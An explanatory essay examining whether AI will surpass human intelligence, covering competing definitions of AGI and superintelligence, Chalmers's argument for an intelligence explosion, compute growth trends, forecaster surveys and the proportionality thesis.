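# Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence, and Can the Two Be Compared?

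## What it means to say that a machine surpasses human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as proving theorems, translating or playing chess. Many researchers in the field predict that machines will become more intelligent than people, perhaps far more. Some opponents, including the technology writer Kevin Kelly, say that the prediction has no clear meaning, rather than that it is false, because intelligence has many sides and different kinds of it cannot be ranked in a single order. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) takes the prediction seriously but grants that it makes sense only if there is such a thing as intelligence and it can be compared between systems, which these critics deny.

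How much people really disagree about whether AI will surpass human intelligence depends on what they mean by it. Those who defend the prediction differ over what the machine has to do and which humans it has to outperform.

### Intelligence as the achievement of goals

Writers on AI mostly define intelligence by what a system can do. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, while narrow AI performs well on only one task or a few related ones. The standard example of narrow AI is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos calls such systems "savants" and counts the pocket calculator as one, so nobody disputes that machines surpassed humans long ago in the narrow sense.

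The dispute is about two other kinds of AI system, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. An AGI is about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is far more capable than people on virtually all the tasks they care about.

"General" and "human-level" intelligence are not quite the same. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a test in which someone asks a new AI system to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. The system can do neither, and its makers explain that it has human-level intelligence and that most people could not do these things either. The paper concludes that humans are not general intelligences at all. The example does not require so strong a conclusion, since people achieve many kinds of goals in many situations, though not every kind in all of them. But the example does show that a machine could match human abilities,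 including their limits, and still be less capable than a machine could easily be.

For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers defines intelligence wholly in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. This sets aside the objection, held by some philosophers, that a machine might reproduce everything a person does and still not be intelligent because it lacked understanding or consciousness. He does this because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point, that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". Whether machines can be conscious is a separate question, and answering it would not affect the dispute about performance.

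### Three definitions of a superior machine

Much of the later discussion draws on a definition by the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and Good inferred that it would design still better machines. The definition is strict because it exempts no activity and no person. The machine has to play chess better than the best player, diagnose illness better than the best physician, and so on through every field. No human has ever been the best in all these fields, so Good's machine must surpass a composite of the best performers.

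The word "all" also causes a small difficulty, because no machine, however clever, can win at noughts and crosses against a person who plays correctly. It can only draw. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe. He therefore requires that, in each cognitive domain, a machine either outperform all humans by a significant margin or achieve the best possible performance.

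The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the requirement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, which Sotos quotes, says that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" permits exceptions, and "of interest" leaves out domains that nobody cares about. The definition does not specify which humans the machine must exceed. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of the book, quotes another of Bostrom's formulations, which sets a more definite human standard, "the best current human minds", but covers a narrower range of tasks, only "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks notes that Bostrom concedes this preliminary version is vague.

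The most demanding definition comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The range of tasks is close to Bostrom's, but ASI is compared with groups the size of a research field or a large corporation instead of individual minds.

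Definitions also differ on whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence: a mind that does what a human does but faster, a collective of many lesser minds, and a mind of higher quality. Genewein and colleagues expect their superintelligence to do the experts' work in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. But Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so making a system faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent.

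### The median person, the best expert and the organised group

The definitions rest on three human standards, and a claim that machines have passed "the human level" may refer to any of them.

The lowest standard is the median person, whom half the population outperforms, but the standard depends on which population is meant. *Levels of AGI* (2024), a grading scheme from another group of DeepMind researchers, compares machines with skilled adults. In the version of its table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The word "skilled" makes a large difference, because the median adult cannot translate from Finnish at all, while the median adult with that skill is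 a working translator. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* describes the same scheme as a comparison with people in general. It also grades AlphaGo as superhuman, while the reproduced table grades it as a virtuoso. Since the two accounts disagree even about a program that plays a single game with fixed rules, one should not expect much precision from grades that cover all of cognition.

Good's standard is the best expert in each field, which is higher than the median person. Chalmers instead defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The most intelligent human would presumably do worse than specialists in most fields, so a machine might qualify as AI+ and still fall short of Good's standard. The comparison with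 a mouse gives a sense of how large the gap is for AI++, but no unit for measuring it.

The large organised group is the highest of the three standards. Genewein and colleagues specify tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on one problem, with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. They fix the date because human performance rises as tools improve. Without a fixed date, people could, in the extreme case, match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative definition, under which a machine counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the result. They object that this standard is even higher, perhaps much higher, and that it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would have become obsolete.

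A group does not automatically perform better than its members. Genewein and colleagues therefore define a group's performance as the best that people recruited from the whole of humanity could achieve, even if the best way is to hand the task to one person. Under this definition, a machine that beats the group on a task also beats the best expert on it, but it could beat the best expert without beating the group.

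A program exactly as able as the median adult at every cognitive task would meet the median standard. It could follow a news report, plan a journey, learn a card game and argue about politics. But neither it nor the median adult could design a new airliner in a lifetime, because that job takes thousands of engineers several years. Even a program equal to the best aeronautical engineer alive could not do it if it had to work alone and at that engineer's pace. Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, between AGI and superintelligence as they define it, though they allow that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

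Programs are easy to copy, which complicates the comparison. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so the fair comparison is with a million copies of the median adult, and nobody knows whether they could design the airliner. Genewein and colleagues list collectives of AI systems as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, but say it is still unclear which kinds of problem can be solved by adding more systems.

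### Profiles, weightings and dominance

After choosing the tasks and the human standard, an evaluator still has to reach one verdict from many results. A capability profile lists a system's performance level on each task. For example, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the profiles of several AI systems on eight dimensions. The systems' strongest dimensions included language, social cognition, and knowledge of facts and concepts. Their weakest included planning, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

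Researchers call an AI system's abilities "jagged" when its mix of strengths and weaknesses would be odd in a human. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe leading AI models as expert on many challenging tasks and unable to do others that most people find simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) reports that AI systems achieve gold-medal results in mathematics competitions, but that simple errors derail their multi-step projects. Genewein and colleagues report that later in 2026, AI systems constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. When a jagged system reaches the level of the median person at most things, it will already be far beyond that level at many, and Genewein and colleagues expect this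 of the first AGI.

A weighting sets how much each task counts when one turns a profile into a single score. If the profile is a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and the weighting is a list of non-negative numbers w₁, …, wₙ, the score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests AI systems on the abilities that a psychological theory of human cognition distinguishes, then reports one score between 0% and 100%, where 100% means AGI. Anyone who produces such a score has to decide how much memory counts relative to reasoning.

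| | Arithmetic | Conversation | Planning | Score, equal weights | Score, planning counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 8 | 9 | 19 | 37 |
| Machine A | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 33 |
| Machine B | 10 | 8 | 9 | 27 | 45 |

Machine A beats the person under equal weights and loses when planning counts for more, even though its marks are the same in both cases. Machine B does at least as well as the person on every task and better on one, a relation called dominance. No choice of positive weights can therefore put the person ahead of machine B.

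A weighting produces a full ranking, in which any two systems are either tied or one is higher. Dominance alone produces a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. In the table, machine B dominates both the person and machine A, but the person and machine A are unranked relative to each other, which is different from being tied. A partial ranking is enough to support the claim that machine B surpasses the person.

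Dominance across all tasks, though, is very hard to achieve, because a single exception rules it out. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the economist Mehmet Ismail (2022) defines a superhuman AGI in nearly these terms: it outperforms a human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any, and experts never judge its play below average. Ismail proves that no such machine can exist if the human plays rationally, can read the machine's code and has a mind that the machine cannot copy or predict.

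The proof needs only one game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop, and the sum at stake grows for as long as they continue. Under standard game theory, each player should stop at the first opportunity. A machine that stops immediately earns less than ordinary people, who mostly continue for a while. If the machine continues instead, it faces an opponent who has read its strategy and knows when to stop. The assumptions are one-sided, and Ismail accepts that a superhuman machine remains possible if any one of them is dropped. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about real machines, though it is better evidence that never being worse than humans at anything is the wrong standard for them.

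Bostrom's definition and that of Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem with the phrase "virtually all". The phrase admits systems like the hypothetical one Sotos uses to illustrate superintelligence, which exceeds human performance in 17 of 20 domains. If that system falls below the human level in even one of the other three, it dominates us only when that domain is left out. Leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero, and a critic may fairly ask who chose that weight.

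## Why the human level is not expected to be a ceiling

Chalmers argues for machines that surpass us by climbing his ladder from AI (at least the level of the average person) to AI+ (above every person) and then to AI++ (far above). He has one premise for each rung:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

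"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most advocates of the idea expect. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater. If people proved unable to build a machine as intelligent as themselves, the equivalence premise would be false, so the condition does not make the argument trivial.

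Equivalence and extension are together enough to produce a machine more intelligent than any person, which would mean the human level is not a ceiling. Amplification, which rests on Good's idea of machines that design better machines, concerns how far above that level machines would go.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence, the claim that AI will reach the human level. The first is that engineers could simulate a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence, so people can produce it too, before long, and human-level AI will therefore exist unless something prevents it. Engineers should get there much faster than evolution did because they have foresight and intelligence, which evolution lacked.

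Chalmers specifies that evolution produced us "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to answer the objection that evolution had help from processes no engineer can reproduce, such as divine intervention or a non-physical mind acting on the brain. Anyone who raises that objection must then deny his claim, and few people who accept the ordinary biological account will want to.

The possibility that evolution was lucky is harder to dismiss. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes a universe in which human-level intelligence develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Intelligent beings in that universe would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the planets where intelligence did not evolve. Our own existence may therefore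 be no evidence of how difficult we were to produce.

Whether the fact that we evolved is evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if drawn at random from all observers of some relevant kind. All evolved observers find that they evolved, whether evolving intelligence is easy or hard, so the finding does not favour either hypothesis. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more probable. Chalmers, replying to his critics, is fairly sympathetic to this assumption. But it would let a person dismiss almost any biological evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some may find this objectionable.

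They therefore look for evidence unaffected by the selection effect, and find some in animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve food without training. Observers did not need clever octopuses or crows to exist, so these animals are evidence that some steps towards intelligence are not hard.

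However, this evidence does not extend to the human level. No other lineage has reached it, so a very improbable step could lie between the crow and the human. All these animals also inherited neurons from their common ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once on Earth. Biologists and astronomers still dispute whether the evolution of human intelligence required very improbable steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes a history without any. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* presents the older view, that there were such steps, as attractive, partly because rare intelligence is the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of it elsewhere.

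A third objection is that evolution was too long and complicated for anyone to repeat. This objection would be strong if engineers had to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. A century of growth at the pace of the preceding years would multiply that by about 10¹⁵, reaching only the bottom of the range.

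Engineers trying to reproduce evolution could greatly reduce the computation required by leaving out processes unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Chalmers argues that engineers don't have to repeat evolution, because a different process that produces intelligence would do. That is surely right, but it weakens the argument somewhat, because what evolution achieved is weaker evidence about a process that does not resemble it.

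After these exchanges Chalmers made the evolutionary argument secondary and put more weight on brain simulation, which seems fair. Still, the luck objection weakens the evolutionary argument more than it weakens the equivalence premise. Even if blind search almost never finds intelligence, engineers can study working brains and train machines on an enormous record of human thought.

Current AI models now provide more direct evidence than octopuses. Genewein and colleagues describe these models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They also report fairly broad agreement that today's methods will not reach AGI without additions, including the ability to keep learning after training.

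### Methods that can be extended

If someone builds a machine as intelligent as the average person, Chalmers expects a more intelligent one to follow because of the method used to build the first. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, we will soon be able to extend it, and extending it will yield AI+. Both steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible.

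Some methods of creating human-level intelligence cannot be improved to create greater intelligence. The standard method today is having children, and getting better at conceiving would not make the children more intelligent. Genetic engineering might change this.

Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain, has a similar defect, because improving the copy's accuracy only brings it closer to the mind of the person copied. Chalmers allows that emulation could still help, since researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, alter them or learn from them how thinking works, but surpassing human intelligence would also require some other method.

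Machine learning practitioners create an initial system and a learning algorithm, then expose the system to data or an environment. They can later improve the algorithm or train the system for longer, and neither procedure is defined in terms of the human level.

Genewein and colleagues cite the game-playing program AlphaZero as a system that, with its design held fixed, learned from its own games until its play at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) was superhuman. But a game has rules that settle who has won, and most of what people do has no comparable way to judge success. A system trained on human writing may also stall near the human level, a worry that does not apply to a program that teaches itself.

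The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+. On his definitions, the extension has to cover the distance from the average person to the most intelligent one. That distance is large in human terms, but human brains already cover it without any change in their basic plan, so it would be odd if an improvable machine could not. The reply is persuasive for the step from AI to AI+, but it does not show that further steps are possible.

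### Whether humans are already near the limit

There is good reason to doubt that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be. This is the strongest form of the claim that there is little room above us, which an opponent could still make after granting all the earlier points. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit. Natural selection selects for whatever leaves the most descendants, and greater intelligence does not always do that. Shulman and Bostrom point out that cleverer brains can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Engineers can run a machine on electricity from a power station, so they do not face the same trade-off.

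Humans are not at the limit on every task. *Human ≠ AGI* lists things that narrow AI could do by 2020 and unaided people could not, such as telling whether someone smokes from a photograph of their retina. The paper also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Human learning is adapted to certain kinds of problem. A learner with fewer such restrictions could do better on other kinds, although it would not necessarily be better at the problems people care about.

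A more modest version of the claim is that humans occupy a local maximum. If intelligence is height in a landscape, a designer who takes only small uphill steps may get stuck on a minor peak. Chalmers answers that the landscape has an enormous number of dimensions, so there are many possible paths, and that designers can leap to a distant slope if it looks promising. Machine learning does not start from the human brain, so even if no path led higher from our own peak, a machine on another hill might not be stuck.

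If higher intelligence is possible, Chalmers sees little reason to expect that humans could build machines as intelligent as themselves but no more intelligent. It would be a coincidence if our ability to create intelligence stopped exactly at our own level. Machines have already surpassed their makers in narrower fields, as AlphaGo did with programmers who could not have beaten it at Go.

Genewein and colleagues mention limits on AI such as the speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the fact that many experiments cannot be hurried, but nothing about these limits suggests a ceiling at the human level in particular. They judge it unlikely that AI will level off around the human level, at least if one counts what groups of AI systems can do together. This leaves open the possibility that an individual machine might level off there while large numbers of machines together went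 further.

### Which digital advantages add ability

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. Some would make a system more capable, and others would only let it do more of the same work. Roughly, an advantage belongs to the first group if it lets a single system do something it could not otherwise do in any amount of time, and to the second if it lets the system do familiar work faster or in more places at once.

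By this test, speed is quantity. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds, and faster hardware would let them think faster as well as read faster, but a slow reader with unlimited time gets to the end of the same books. (Genewein and colleagues count the speed of taking in and putting out information separately from the speed of thought.)

Nobody has unlimited time, so a machine's speed would matter to anyone competing with it for a result, whether or not speed counts as intelligence. Chalmers's stated position is that the two are independent, but he imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and he places it many levels beyond us. He concedes that the boundary is hard to draw, and suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and then stipulating which of them count as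 intelligence.

The case for memory adding ability is stronger. Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally because they cannot keep the intermediate results in mind, and more time does not help. Pencil and paper help with multiplication because it divides into steps, but they are less useful for noticing that a fact in one field bears on a problem in another, since someone has to have both in mind to notice it. A system that remembers much of the internet and can work with thousands of pages at once might make connections that no individual could.

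Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that running more copies of a system does not make any one of them more intelligent, although a large organisation of copies might achieve much more than one alone. They consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical systems can gain from working together, because human groups benefit from having members with different skills.

Sharing experience can make each AI system more capable, and having many copies makes sharing worthwhile. If a thousand copies of a program each spend a day on a different problem, developers can use all thousand records to train the next version, which then has skills that no single copy had time to acquire. Copies can even exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings, whereas human surgeons have to teach each other by talking and demonstrating. However, Genewein and colleagues note that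 watching a record of somebody else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to decide.

The remaining advantage is that a program can move from one computer to another. This lets a system outlast its hardware and use a faster or larger machine without starting again, though moving does not by itself increase the system's abilities or the number of systems.

Brains have advantages too. Analogue computation, which does not use digits, could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also report the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that our slowness is partly a strength, because people can take in and pass on so little information that they have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine without this limit might never need to. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of our abstractions anyway, but it is unclear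 whether this is enough.

### How fast computing power grows

Most of these advantages depend on the supply of computing power, or compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithms have improved as well, so that reaching a given level of performance takes about a third as much computing each year as it did the year before, which is equivalent to having three times the hardware. Since each trend multiplies the effect of the others, the combined growth is:

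1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

Together, these trends increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues round the growth down to a factor of 10 per year. If the trends lasted a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion, and for every AI system that can run today, we could run more copies than there are people.

Small changes in the assumed growth rates make a large difference over ten years. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year rather than threefold, which would make the total after a decade about a thousand times larger. Spending, however, cannot grow 2.5 times a year forever. If it stops growing and only hardware and algorithms improve, they expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would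 cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

Even if effective compute grows tenfold a year, machines may not become ten times more able each year. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a system's score on some test. The score would then rise by ten points a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. If the score instead grew in proportion to compute, it would rise tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both patterns possible, along with anything in between. Measuring proportional growth in ability also requires a scale on which "twice as able" means something, and a test score does not automatically provide one.

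Chess illustrates why more computing power can bring diminishing returns. A player has around thirty legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examined every line of play would not see even one move further ahead with ten times the computing power. Strong programs do better because they learn which lines to ignore. According to Genewein and colleagues, raw search also fails in nearly every other realistic field, and progress comes from searching more efficiently. They report that AI models have improved predictably with compute, data and model size. However, they also report that developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade, and that it is uncertain how well machine-generated data can replace it.

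Even if improving individual systems brings diminishing returns, the number of systems could still grow. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones did, and find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence. That is plausible under their definition, which compares a machine with large groups of experts, but less clear under Chalmers's, because speed does not count and each system would still be only as intelligent as a person.

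### What forecasters expect

Predictions in this field have a poor record. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, expected an intelligence explosion by 2021. Chalmers was more cautious in 2010, when he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

A more systematic source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it happened at all. "AGI" here meant a commercially available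 system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

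The years in these answers depend on the condition, so the answers don't amount to even odds of AGI by the middle of the century. A forecaster who gave both median expert answers would put the chance by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would reach even odds some time between 2050 and 2065.

The forecasts may be too slow. The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's paper on an earlier survey from late 2025, reports that AI had already outpaced most of the panel's near-term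 expectations on benchmarks.

Other forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a number of people, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, while only one had done so during 2025. This swing suggests that people react strongly to the latest models, which is a reason not to rely on any particular year. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports slightly shorter timelines. One of its milestones is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

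The panel's question uses the word "intelligence" only in the name "artificial general intelligence", which it defines by two conditions that don't mention intelligence. The conditions specify occupations, a percentile and a price, so people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on what would meet them. The definition also sets a higher bar than the average person, since nobody alive performs at the 90th percentile in every profession. But it still depends on which tasks are counted. The conditions cover only paid, non-physical work, so a machine could meet them and still be worse than most people at raising a child. It could also fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, however important those tasks are.

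## Machines that design better machines

If Chalmers's first two premises, equivalence and extension, are true, machines would surpass the most intelligent person. If his third, amplification, is also true, they would do so by a wide margin. The third premise rests on an inference by Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine must be better at it than people are. If people designed the machine, it can design something better than itself, and its successor can presumably do the same. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines.

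The first step is hard to dispute given Good's definition, because a machine that designs better than its makers can improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. But the improvement might be tiny, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the next machine will improve on itself by as much.

### Good's inference as an induction

Chalmers rewrites the inference as a mathematical induction, an argument that establishes a first step and then shows that each step leads to another. He calls the first machine more intelligent than any person AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ, and so on up the series. The argument then runs:

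1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever an AIₙ exists, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the series continues without end, there will be AI++.

The first premise is true by definition. The third is nearly so, once Chalmers stipulates that δ is a ratio and that superintelligence means some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if AI₁ is 20% more intelligent than its designers, the best machine it can design must be at least 20% more intelligent than the best they could design.

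McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step has to be at least δ. That is correct, but it only moves the disagreement to the second premise, since someone who expects shrinking gains will deny that the next AIₙ₊₁ ever arrives. Chalmers accepts that the proportionality thesis is open to question. He thinks the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on it, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

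The thesis needs to hold only for one type of system that people can build, rather than every possible mind, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a narrower ability, such as programming.

### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Suppose a person and the system that starts the series both score 100 on some scale of intelligence. If every generation scores 20% higher than the last, the score after n generations is 100 × 1.2ⁿ, which passes 10,000 at the 26th generation. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, a possibility that Chalmers himself raises. The series still never ends, and every machine in it is more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain levels off at about 21%.

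| Generation | Steady 20% gains | Halving gains | Steady 20% gains, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 120 | 110 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 173 | 118 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 249 | 121 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 619 | 121 | 2.79 |
| 26 | 11,448 | 121 | 4.06 |

Good's inference applies equally to both series, because in both, each machine designs a better one. Whether the result is an explosion or a modest improvement depends only on whether the proportionality thesis holds.

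Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in the resulting designs. Alan Turing was perhaps not enormously more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers thinks that, if anything, a 10% gain in intelligence would lead to a next gain of much more than 10%.

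This example is weak support for such a strong claim. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and so doesn't show what would happen by the twentieth generation. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Greater intelligence evidently doesn't always bring greater design ability, but the thesis requires the two to increase together.

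A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity would limit the gains anyway. A defender of Good's argument can plausibly say that machine design has no such fixed limit, but the parody shows that the form of Good's inference is not enough by itself to establish its conclusion.

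### Why the result depends on the scale

The last column of the table gives the logarithm of each score in the steady series, the power to which 10 is raised to get that score. The machines and their order are the same, but on this scale intelligence rises by a constant 0.08 per generation. The percentage gain falls from 4% at the start to 2% by the 26th generation, so the proportionality thesis is false on this scale. The 26th machine is about twice as intelligent as a person, and a hundredfold rise would take about 2,500 generations.

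Chalmers accepts that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements. But intuition is not precise enough to choose between scales. Most people would agree that Turing was more intelligent than average, but few could say by what percentage.

The choice of scale is also a practical difficulty, as game-playing programs show. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord notes that researchers rate chess programs by Elo score, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On that measure, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, so their odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially, and both steady and exponential are accurate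 descriptions of their progress. Ord adds that even if everybody agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would still be very unclear what numbers to assign them.

Rescaling can also create an apparent explosion where there was none. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a scale for chess on which perfect play scores 1. A program that climbs from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 is running out of room to improve. On a new scale of 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same results become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible and doubts that the infinite scale reflects a real explosion. Ord gives an everyday example in which a system stops making mistakes, so its average time between failures becomes infinite while its success rate only reaches 100%.

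If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore argues that such growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure than exponential growth is, though the chess and reliability examples show that the choice can still matter.

None of these rescalings changes which of two systems is more intelligent, and the claim that machines will surpass people depends only on that ranking. The proportionality thesis also depends on comparing the sizes of gains at different levels, so "20% more intelligent" has to mean the same thing at the bottom of the series as at the top.

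### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

The amplification premise also requires superintelligence to come soon after AI+, so the time each generation takes matters. At one generation a year, the hundredfold rise takes 26 years. Chalmers expects later generations to come faster because their designers will run on faster hardware. In 1985, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out an extreme version of this idea. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on the latest computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

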